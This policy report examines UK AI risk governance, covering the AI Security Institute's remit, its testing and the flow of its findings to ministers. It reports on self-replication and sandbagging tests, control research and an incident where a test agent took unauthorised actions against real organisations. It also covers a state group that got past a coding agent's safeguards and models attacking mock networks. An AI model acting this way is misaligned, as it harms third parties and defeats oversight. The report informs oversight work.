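Computer Weekly reported that ministers defended the change in the House of Lords by arguing that science and AI increasingly affect every area of policy, so the government should not treat them in isolation. CAIRF's position supports this argument, because it had to persuade other departments to deal with risks that DSIT did not own. The Cabinet Office is better placed to do that because it already coordinates departments. It also runs the NSRA, so if it now holds the AI Risk Register too, officials could compare the two lists without working across departments, and could move a loss-of-control scenario into the NSRA if they thought emergency planners needed one.

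Burnham has paid attention to AISI's work since the move. At the end of November he drew on its research when he warned the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. It is hard to know how much the reorganisation contributed to this, because Rishi Sunak held an international summit on AI safety in 2023, when DSIT was in charge of AI, and a major cyber attack had just given Burnham a separate reason to worry.

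The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, accepts that DSIT struggled at first to influence other departments, but argues that Burnham should have given it more backing because it could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. Three departments with wider briefs must now work out who does what, and neither of the AI minister's two departments runs the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also points out that being at the centre of government does not guarantee influence, since the service struggled to change how departments used technology when it was in the Cabinet Office.

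Much of this criticism concerns public services and digital policy rather than catastrophic risk. Responsibility for disinformation, one of the government's own examples of AI risk, may even have become clearer. *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that giving DCMS the lead brings coherence to previously scattered work.

The objection about lost time and staff applies more directly to the risk register. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI, wrote before the government confirmed the decision that abolishing DSIT "would be a big mistake", according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*. Raconteur reported that he thought it would waste valuable time. AISI's own chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise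 at random. A risk register depends on a few specialists who remember why they gave a risk a certain score and which official in another department agreed to deal with it. If they leave during a reorganisation, their successors may inherit the document without the working relationships that made it useful.

The Taskforce's purpose is another reason for doubt. Its published remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, and it is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce, which had to obtain Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Its officials may be reluctant to tell ministers that a risk is a reason to slow down. DSIT had a similar conflict because it promoted the AI industry while keeping the AI risk register. Leung's job as the Taskforce's security adviser is to raise such concerns, but she only advises, and the government has not said that she or anyone else on the Taskforce is accountable for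 the register.

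## The 2025 change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The UK had an earlier AI taskforce before the AI Taskforce of 2026. Rishi Sunak's government announced it in April 2023, gave it £100 million and later turned it into the body that is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ollie Ilott, who leads the work of the new Taskforce, also directed the earlier one.

The AI Security Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers wanted to help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI. In September 2023 they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). That November, at the Bletchley Park summit, they made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Officials elsewhere in the technology department, DSIT,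 kept the taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in the public sector. The government had already steered the body towards serious risks twice before it changed the name again in February 2025.

### The original remit

In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and share its findings with governments, companies and the public. DSIT expected the early tests to cover four subjects:

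- abilities that could help people cause harm, for example through cyber crime, chemistry, biology or disinformation
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of the safeguards on AI systems
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

In 2023, DSIT defined "AI safety" broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and tampering. Ministers used "security" in 2025 to mean national security and protection from crime, so the new name did not imply the small and rather technical job that the 2023 definition would have given the institute.

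The institute was not a regulator. It could not block a model's release, it would not certify any model as safe, and it depended on developers' voluntary cooperation for access. DSIT's most senior official answered for the taskforce's spending, and DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for its work. But the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to both the technology secretary and the Prime Minister.

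Security officials were involved from the beginning. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put three on its first advisory board, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. They were Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. DSIT also used national security to justify having a state testing body, arguing that some tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

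The founding plan also linked the institute to the AI Risk Register. DSIT wanted the institute to work with CAIRF, which kept the register, to bring up-to-date information about frontier AI into government. This is good evidence that officials meant test results to inform the government's view of AI risks, but it does not show how often the two teams exchanged findings or whether a result ever changed an entry.

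### The Munich announcement

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists were studying how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks, and how it could undermine human control. He said that they were not politicians, and should not be, and that they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias or discrimination.

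Kyle also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would partner with the Home Office, partly to find ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would assess the scientific capabilities of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. He told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and said the government would share those results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

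Kyle devoted part of the speech to loss of control, which he said would be catastrophic. The government's press release from the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, left this subject out. Its examples were weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Someone who read only the press release could easily have concluded that the institute had stopped working on AI systems that cause harm without a human attacker.

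Some of the coverage gave that impression. The headline of Meyer's (2025) Fortune report, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, announced the end of the safety work. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" for cyber security and crime, and compared the government's attitude with the United States'. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* presented the change as a move from preventing harm to defending against it.

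Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. He repeated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but added that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves. He thus included loss of control in both the speech and the letter, so its absence from the press release was probably a matter of presentation.

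### What AISI worked on before and after

In the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. The membership of the 2023 advisory board supports Hogarth's claim. But AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had shifted to "a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's claim.

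The comparison below draws on what the institute published about its work in each period.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | AI Security Institute, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Among its first tests | Continued |
| Other crime | Little published work | New team, with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous systems | More tests, and a team working on ways to control AI systems |
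| Alignment | General plans for safety research | Separate team and a large grant programme |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of its work on societal impacts | Separate team |
| Wider effects on society | Grants and a resilience programme from 2024 | Separate research area |
| Bias and discrimination | In the remit, with some early studies | Excluded |

Work on keeping AI under human control grew. *Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2025, describes one team that tests whether AI systems could escape human control and another that studies how to restrain systems whose goals may not match their operators'. A third works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. By then AISI had built a set of 50 tasks to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. According to Beaumont, it also tried out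 methods for detecting models that hide their abilities during tests.

AISI also funded safety research under its new name. A few weeks after the renaming, the government launched a fund for research on misuse, human oversight, alignment and society's resilience to AI. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, which by then had £27 million. Some of that money came from outside partners, so the total overstates what the government spent. Even so, the funding is hard to reconcile with the idea that AISI had abandoned safety research to fight cyber crime.

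The work on society is harder to judge because AISI reorganised it. In the research agenda, AISI called Societal Resilience a new activity for 2025. However, Hogarth had already said in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the government was about to announce a programme on it. AISI opened a related grant round in October 2024 and made 20 awards in April 2025. The new team planned to study overreliance on AI, unstable markets, job losses, unreliable outputs that endanger health, and the mass spread of AI-generated content.

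This list largely counters TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, which contrasted the new focus on security with a wider idea of safety that included misinformation and effects on society. AISI continued to work on both subjects. A separate team studies how AI can persuade and manipulate people, and in 2025 it published an experiment in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants.

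AISI gave some of these subjects more attention than others. In one account of its societal work, it included fraud and instability in the financial system among its priorities, but said only that it was interested in monitoring effects on jobs, information, education, healthcare and justice. The 2026 Budget also provided separate funding for understanding AI's effects on employment. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put this at £10 million a year, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) listed £23 million for an AI Economics Institute. AISI may have less reason to study jobs if another institute specialises in them.

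### Staff and money

AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by that May. According to the AI Security Institute's *About*, it had over 100 technical staff by June 2026. Some of that growth probably happened before the renaming, but the institute plainly did not scale back when it changed its name.

In 2023 DSIT promised to keep funding the institute at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it still needed the money. In June 2025, four months after the renaming, the government allocated it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI put its funding at £66 million a year in 2026, a rate at which the £240 million would last just over three and a half years. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

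These figures are not directly comparable with the £100 million of 2023, because that money also covered the taskforce's work on adopting AI. The totals also do not show how much AISI spends on each subject, so a bigger budget is compatible with a shift towards cyber security and crime. The evidence that work on alignment and control grew comes from the teams, grants and publications.

### Where the work on bias went

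The institute had studied bias in AI models. In one experiment, the AI Safety Institute (2024) asked a language model for career advice on behalf of invented teenagers who differed in sex or in their parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended this 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. The institute also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes.

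But AISI was moving away from this subject a year before Kyle's speech. In the same document, it said it would concentrate on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. In October 2024, it gave manipulation and unsafe advice as examples of the societal impacts it tested for. AISI had chosen to prioritize other work, but Kyle ruled the subject out, which would make it much harder for AISI to return to it if a model proved badly discriminatory.

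With bias excluded from AISI's work, developers could now release a biased model that no government team has checked for bias. In 2023 DSIT argued for a state testing body because companies did not test their systems to a common standard and outsiders could not check their results. Those reasons apply to discrimination as well as to weapons. AISI also has access to some models before release, which an outside researcher studying hiring or lending would probably not have.

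Kyle told Onwurah that DSIT was dealing with bias in other ways. It ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on solutions to bias, and promoted AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. Neither directly replaces testing frontier models, and the government has since abolished DSIT. His stronger argument was that AISI should concentrate on the most serious risks. Its specialists are scarce, and tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons have to happen inside government, while universities can study biased career advice once a model is public.

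Losing this work probably matters little for the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), because biased advice is not an emergency on the scale the NSRA covers. But the AI Risk Register also includes harms to the economy and society, so CAIRF would have needed to find evidence on discrimination elsewhere.

AISI's testing does not guarantee protection, even from harms within its remit. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, she asked whether it was time to review the UK's voluntary approach. Her complaint was about AISI's lack of power over releases, which the change of name did not address.

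### Closer ties with security agencies

AISI's relationships with the security agencies became closer. Its research agenda lists the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research among its partners. AISI works with the Home Office, national security bodies and the police to identify how criminals might use AI. In 2025 it ran exercises and briefings to help national security partners and other parts of government plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis.

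Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director in the second half of 2025. His appointment matters more than a seat on an advisory board because a director can set priorities and knows which officials to call. But AISI did not become an intelligence agency. The leaders beneath him included former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and AISI remained part of DSIT until it moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet in 2026.

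The new criminal misuse work took time to develop. In July, five months after Kyle announced the team, UKTN (2025) reported that AISI was advertising for someone to lead it. By contrast, AISI could continue its cyber and weapons testing with people and contacts it already had.

### Accidents and loss of control

A security label could affect which AI dangers reach the NSRA, because security officials usually start from a human attacker, as does the NSRA's method for malicious risks. That approach is poorly suited to a fault in a widely used model or a system that escapes its operators' control. If the label had this effect on AISI, the institute would likely have published less about accidents and loss of control after February 2025, or treated them mainly as side effects of human misuse.

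AISI's publications are mostly evidence against this. AISI expanded its alignment and control work, and it borrowed techniques from nuclear power and aviation to study how AI systems might escape control. One, fault tree analysis, starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, whether or not anyone intended harm. The Societal Resilience team is also interested in accidental harms, such as those from unreliable outputs and from interacting AI agents destabilising markets. In November 2026 AISI's directors were still warning the Prime Minister about human oversight of AI.

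The security framing has influenced how AISI describes this work. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the Alignment Project as seeking ways to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security". The control team's research assumes that the AI system might be working against its operators, much as a company's security staff plan for a disloyal employee. This framing makes loss of control easier to discuss with security officials because it gives them an adversary to consider. It is less helpful for failures in which a system has no harmful aim but does the wrong thing in thousands of places at once.

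The 2026 Budget gives the hypothesis more support, though it reflects the priorities of the whole government. Of the roughly £415 million for AI security that techUK itemised, £165 million was for biosecurity, £60 million for a national cyber shield and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's networks. Professional Security reported £40 million for the unit on rogue AI agents, less than any of those three sums. Some of the larger sums could also help against an out-of-control AI system, since a network with fewer weaknesses is harder for any intruder to enter.

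AISI's partnerships show a similar imbalance. It can work with the NCSC on cyber attacks and the Home Office on crime, and both can pass its findings to the departments responsible for those risks. In its 2025 agenda, AISI mentioned regular discussions with AI developers and other researchers for its work on autonomous systems, but named no department. It also planned to relate its cyber tests to real-world harm so that officials could use them in risk assessments, but set no equivalent goal for autonomous systems, control or alignment. It may have unpublished goals for these areas, because it said it could not publish all its methods and objectives.

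## How the AI Security Institute's findings reach decision-makers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can warn ministers about an unreleased model only if the developer lets it test the model first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that companies give this access voluntarily. By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

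In its cyber tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models with some of their safety filters switched off and with access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, because it wants to know what they could do if someone misused them. This requires more than an ordinary customer's account, since a researcher who paid to use the same model would normally be subject to those filters.

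The government does not appear to have published the terms of these arrangements. Outsiders therefore do not know how long AISI has access to a model, or whether a developer can comment on a finding before anyone else sees it, either of which could delay a warning.

### From test to finding

AISI uses different kinds of test for different subjects. The simplest are sets of questions that a computer marks. In others, AISI puts a model on a mock computer network or asks specialists to break the model's safeguards. It also runs uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help.

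AISI then has to work out what a score means. In biology, for example, it asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory experiments. Two AI graders score each protocol out of 10, and anything below 5 lacks at least one essential component. A protocol could score well and still fail in practice, so AISI tested a selection of them in a laboratory.

Other organisations sometimes help design the tests. AISI built its hardest mock company network, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI does not appear to have said publicly who approves its findings or whether outside experts review them before they go to ministers.

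### Who can stop or delay a finding

The best public evidence about who controls publication comes from November 2026, when, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter to him. The letter might otherwise have stayed private. Until July 2026, AISI was a directorate of the technology department rather than a separate public body, and it is still part of central government. Ministers could therefore presumably tell it to withhold a report, though there is no known case of this.

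AISI also decides to leave some things out. It does not publish the details of its high-risk tests, in case someone misuses them.

AISI has, however, published findings that reflected badly on its own work. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run one cyber challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI published an account on 4 August. It is not clear whether a minister had to approve its publication.

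| Who | How they could stop or delay a finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withhold the model | Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model |
| US government | Ask American developers to wait for a US review | Press reports of September 2026, which a British official confirmed |
| AISI | Leave details out of its reports | Its stated practice for high-risk tests |
| Ministers | Tell AISI not to publish | Inferred from AISI's place in government |
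| Security agencies | Insist on secrecy for sensitive details | Inferred from their work with AISI |

A developer or the US government can act before the test takes place, leaving British ministers with no finding to see, even in private.

### Five routes out of the institute

If AISI tells a developer about a way round a model's safeguards, the developer can repair them before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described this as part of AISI's work in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some have become much harder to exploit. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the time AISI's specialists needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI's feedback may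 have contributed to this, although developers also have their own testers and reasons to improve.

Developers have no known duty to fix problems AISI finds or to delay a release because of them. In October 2026 Narayan told them not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, but this was an appeal, not an order. A month earlier, a committee chair had asked the government, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

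The AI Security Institute (AISI) briefs its security partners confidentially, so little of this work is on the public record. In its factsheet on the Trends Report, AISI said that its findings feed into its daily work with these partners, and that the NCSC and defence science agencies work closely with it. The results sometimes become public. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, and the NCSC published advice alongside the result, so the two bodies had evidently shared the finding in advance. But the NCSC chose to respond, and no published rule requires a security agency to act on what AISI tells it.

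The AI Security Institute advises ministers through letters and conversations. Ministers have quoted this advice, which is good evidence that it reaches them. They are free to reject it, and if they do so privately, the public may never know.

Public reports reach the most people, but their readers have the least obligation to respond. AISI did not intend the Trends Report to make policy recommendations, according to DIGIT. The government is expected to reply to Commons select committee reports, but no such convention is known to apply to AISI's reports.

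The evidence for exchanges with foreign institutes is less specific. AISI lists international counterparts among the users of its findings, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These statements show that the UK wants to share its findings, but they don't show which governments have received which test results. A foreign government that receives a finding has no known obligation to act on it.

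### The Trends Report of December 2025

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. The report combined two years of AISI's own test results, covering language models released between 2022 and October 2025, with some outside research. AISI wanted to show general trends and avoided comparing particular models or companies. This may have made it easier to publish results from models that developers had shared in confidence, but readers could not use the report to decide whether one company's model was too dangerous to buy.

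Some of AISI's results bear directly on catastrophic risk. People without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that used only the internet. In simplified tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI also found that models could sometimes hide their abilities when told to, but it had no evidence that any had tried to do this or to copy themselves without prompting.

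None of these results is an estimate of likelihood. Someone who can write a feasible protocol still needs a laboratory, materials and a wish to do harm. AISI warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, but the officials who score the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) have to assess risks two or five years ahead.

One of the main figures also went out of date quickly. AISI measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone, based on how long a human expert would need, and found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI described eight months as an upper bound, so the real doubling time could have been shorter. ITPro reported that by February 2026 newer models had brought the estimate below five months. A risk owner who used the published figure without asking AISI for a newer one could have badly underestimated how fast these capabilities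 were growing.

The government said in the factsheet that it would use the report to inform policy decisions. It did not name a decision or mention the NSRA.

### The Mythos findings of April 2026

The AI Security Institute's results on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a quicker and more visible effect. The institute found that Mythos continued the improvement in earlier models' results on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The larger change was in simulated attacks with many steps, where Mythos did significantly better than earlier models.

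AISI was careful about what this proved. It had given Mythos access to the system and explicit instructions to attack it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI later explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that one of the simulations used a small network with weak defences. However, Mythos performed better when AISI gave it more computing power, so the published results might not show its best performance.

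Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders in a letter on 15 April that the most serious cyber attacks had depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise. The ministers called on company boards to take responsibility for cyber security, as they had before. AISI's evidence therefore seems to have affected the letter's timing and urgency more than its advice. The letter put no legal duty on the companies.

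The signatures show who in government knew about the finding. Liz Kendall ran the technology department, which then included AISI. When Dan Jarvis put his name to AISI's evidence in mid-April, he was a minister in the Cabinet Office, which runs the NSRA.

That is evidence of influence on ministers, but not that the finding had entered the NSRA. Two ministers can agree on a letter in a few days, but a change to the NSRA depends on the departments responsible for the affected risks. The public score for cyber attacks was unchanged in the July register, but this does not show whether those departments changed the NSRA.

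### The letter of November 2026

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November. He quoted it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and the government published it that afternoon.

The letter was about AI companies using their own models to build better ones. If this work no longer needed people, each system could design a more capable successor, which is called recursive self-improvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. They also thought that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. From these two concerns, they concluded that AI could outrun human oversight.

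The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised the evidence behind the letter. The directors drew on three years of AISI's research into what models can do, how they behave and how well safeguards work. They also used information from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations:

- Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.
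- AI made a substantial contribution to more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, but the company had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.
- The average OpenAI researcher managed nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work by AI agents each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.
- In September, OpenAI's use of agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, at the prices it charges customers and leaving out the researchers' shares in the company.

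AISI can test a model's safeguards itself, but it cannot easily check how much of a company's research the model is doing. So much of the evidence that self-improvement is getting closer comes from the companies' own estimates, as the directors acknowledged. A company might overstate its progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation. Even if the estimates are accurate, six days' worth of agent work may not produce six days' worth of useful results, because someone has to check the work and may throw much of it away.

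One of the directors' main worries was a shortage of people to check AI systems' work. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can review, companies will have to give some of the reviewing to other AI systems, and an error those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This could happen well before AI development is fully automated, so the warning does not depend entirely on recursive self-improvement.

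The directors thought AI research could speed up considerably as early as 2027, but they were open about not knowing whether it would, or by how much. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow the research, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results without help. The letter included the phrase "highly uncertain", and Burnham read it out to the MPs.

Burnham committed the UK to putting AI at the top of the agenda for its 2027 G20 presidency and set up the Cabinet committee on AI. He was acting partly in response to AISI's letter, but also after speaking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and while dealing with the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. On the day of his appearance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of developing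 its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The report does not connect the delay with AISI's letter.

The letter would be harder to use in the NSRA than in a speech. In the published accounts, the directors give no probability and describe no particular emergency, and "significant consequences for harm" could mean almost anything from a series of cyber attacks to a worldwide disaster. But the possible start date of 2027 is well within the NSRA's assessment periods. Officials who took the warning seriously would have reason to write a scenario now, even if they had to record very low confidence in its score.

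### The dispute over access

Two months before the letter, AISI had seemed at risk of losing early access to the models it most needed to test. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. The Financial Times reported that the company had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer.

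De Zoete confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He also wrote that AISI still received some of the world's most capable models before release, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this way. The Tribune quoted AISI as saying that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States, not just the institute.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Politico relied on two sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security.

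The American account comes from that unnamed official, who said the White House wanted to examine the models and secure US systems before American companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. The White House did not immediately comment. Anthropic declined to discuss the report, but when it announced Mythos 5.1 it said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

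One British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported, while others played down its importance. The UK government said publicly that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with both companies.

The US official described the request as one for a delay, not a permanent ban. That would explain how AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before its release, if American testers had seen it first. But a delay can do much of the damage of a ban. If a US review ended the day before a model went on sale, AISI would have no time to help the developer fix its safeguards, and the NCSC would learn what the model could do only when criminals did.

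On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He said the government had worked for several weeks with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had included a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. In *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*, published by LBC, the Press Association described the result as a reversal of a White House ban.

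Narayan's evidence was weaker than that description suggests. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His word "retain" also implies that the UK had never lost access, although AISI had clearly lacked access to Mythos 5.1. The US government does not appear to have given its own account of what it agreed to.

By 1 December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, with its safeguards switched off, so OpenAI was still cooperating. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) does not make clear whether AISI received the model before its release. There is no similar public evidence about Mythos 5.1. AISI said it planned to try Zero Energy on other companies' models, but did not name them.

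Even full access before release would still leave some models untested while companies use them internally. In their November letter, AISI's directors pointed out that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. These could include the models that do the most to speed up AI research. Unless developers let AISI test models while they are being used internally, the government will have to rely on what the companies choose to report.

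## Turning a test result into a risk score

To turn a test result from the AI Security Institute (AISI) into a score in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), officials need to know who can obtain the model, whether its safeguards hold, how many people would use it to attack and how skilled they are, how well real targets defend themselves, and how much damage a successful attack would do. The UK government does not appear to have published a calculation that combines these factors for AI.

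### The 32-step attack

AISI's best-known cyber test is "The Last Ones", a mock company network. A model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones for scoring, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

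AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three times out of ten.

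Ten attempts is a small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 7–65% for three successes and 26–88% for six. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap this large would turn up by chance more than a third of the time. The better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's other mock network, an industrial one called Cooling Tower. The April version never finished it, and the newer version finished it in three of ten attempts.

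These intervals account only for random variation between runs, not for how realistic the test network was. AISI acknowledged that the network differed from a real one. The model had access from the start, faced no active defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

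AISI's set-up could also understate what an attacker might achieve. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and the model was still making progress at the cap. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that introduced the two networks, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same gain in performance, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. A hostile state could pay for much more computing power than AISI used.

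### What the test leaves out

A dangerous model adds little to the national risk while only its developer and a few vetted customers can use it, but this rarely lasts long. GPT-5.5 matched the April result within weeks, and the AI Security Institute found that freely downloadable models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in early and mid 2025. The NSRA assesses malicious risks over the next two years, so officials scoring a cyber attack should probably assume that attackers will have a free equivalent of today's best model for most of that period.

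Safeguards may not hold even when the developer controls the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial coding agent for espionage in 2025 by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

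That group was presumably capable of espionage before it had AI. AI may matter more by increasing the number of people who can carry out attacks. Jackson and colleagues also describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used a coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. But nobody outside government can say how common such attacks are. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures for either AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms or the resulting breaches.

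Defences are the hardest factor to judge from AISI's spring results. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that in March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Three months later, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study using several more realistic mock networks, likewise found that models left warning signs when they faced defences, and that their results varied greatly from run to run. Some of this evidence is already out of date, because two OpenAI models have since broken into AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy. Warning signs also protect an organisation only if someone responds in time, and a small water company may have nobody watching its network at night.

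Defences also affect what a success rate means. On an undefended network, an attacker can try again. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, so the difference between 30% and 60% matters less than it seems. On a defended network, the first failure might alert the victim and end the campaign.

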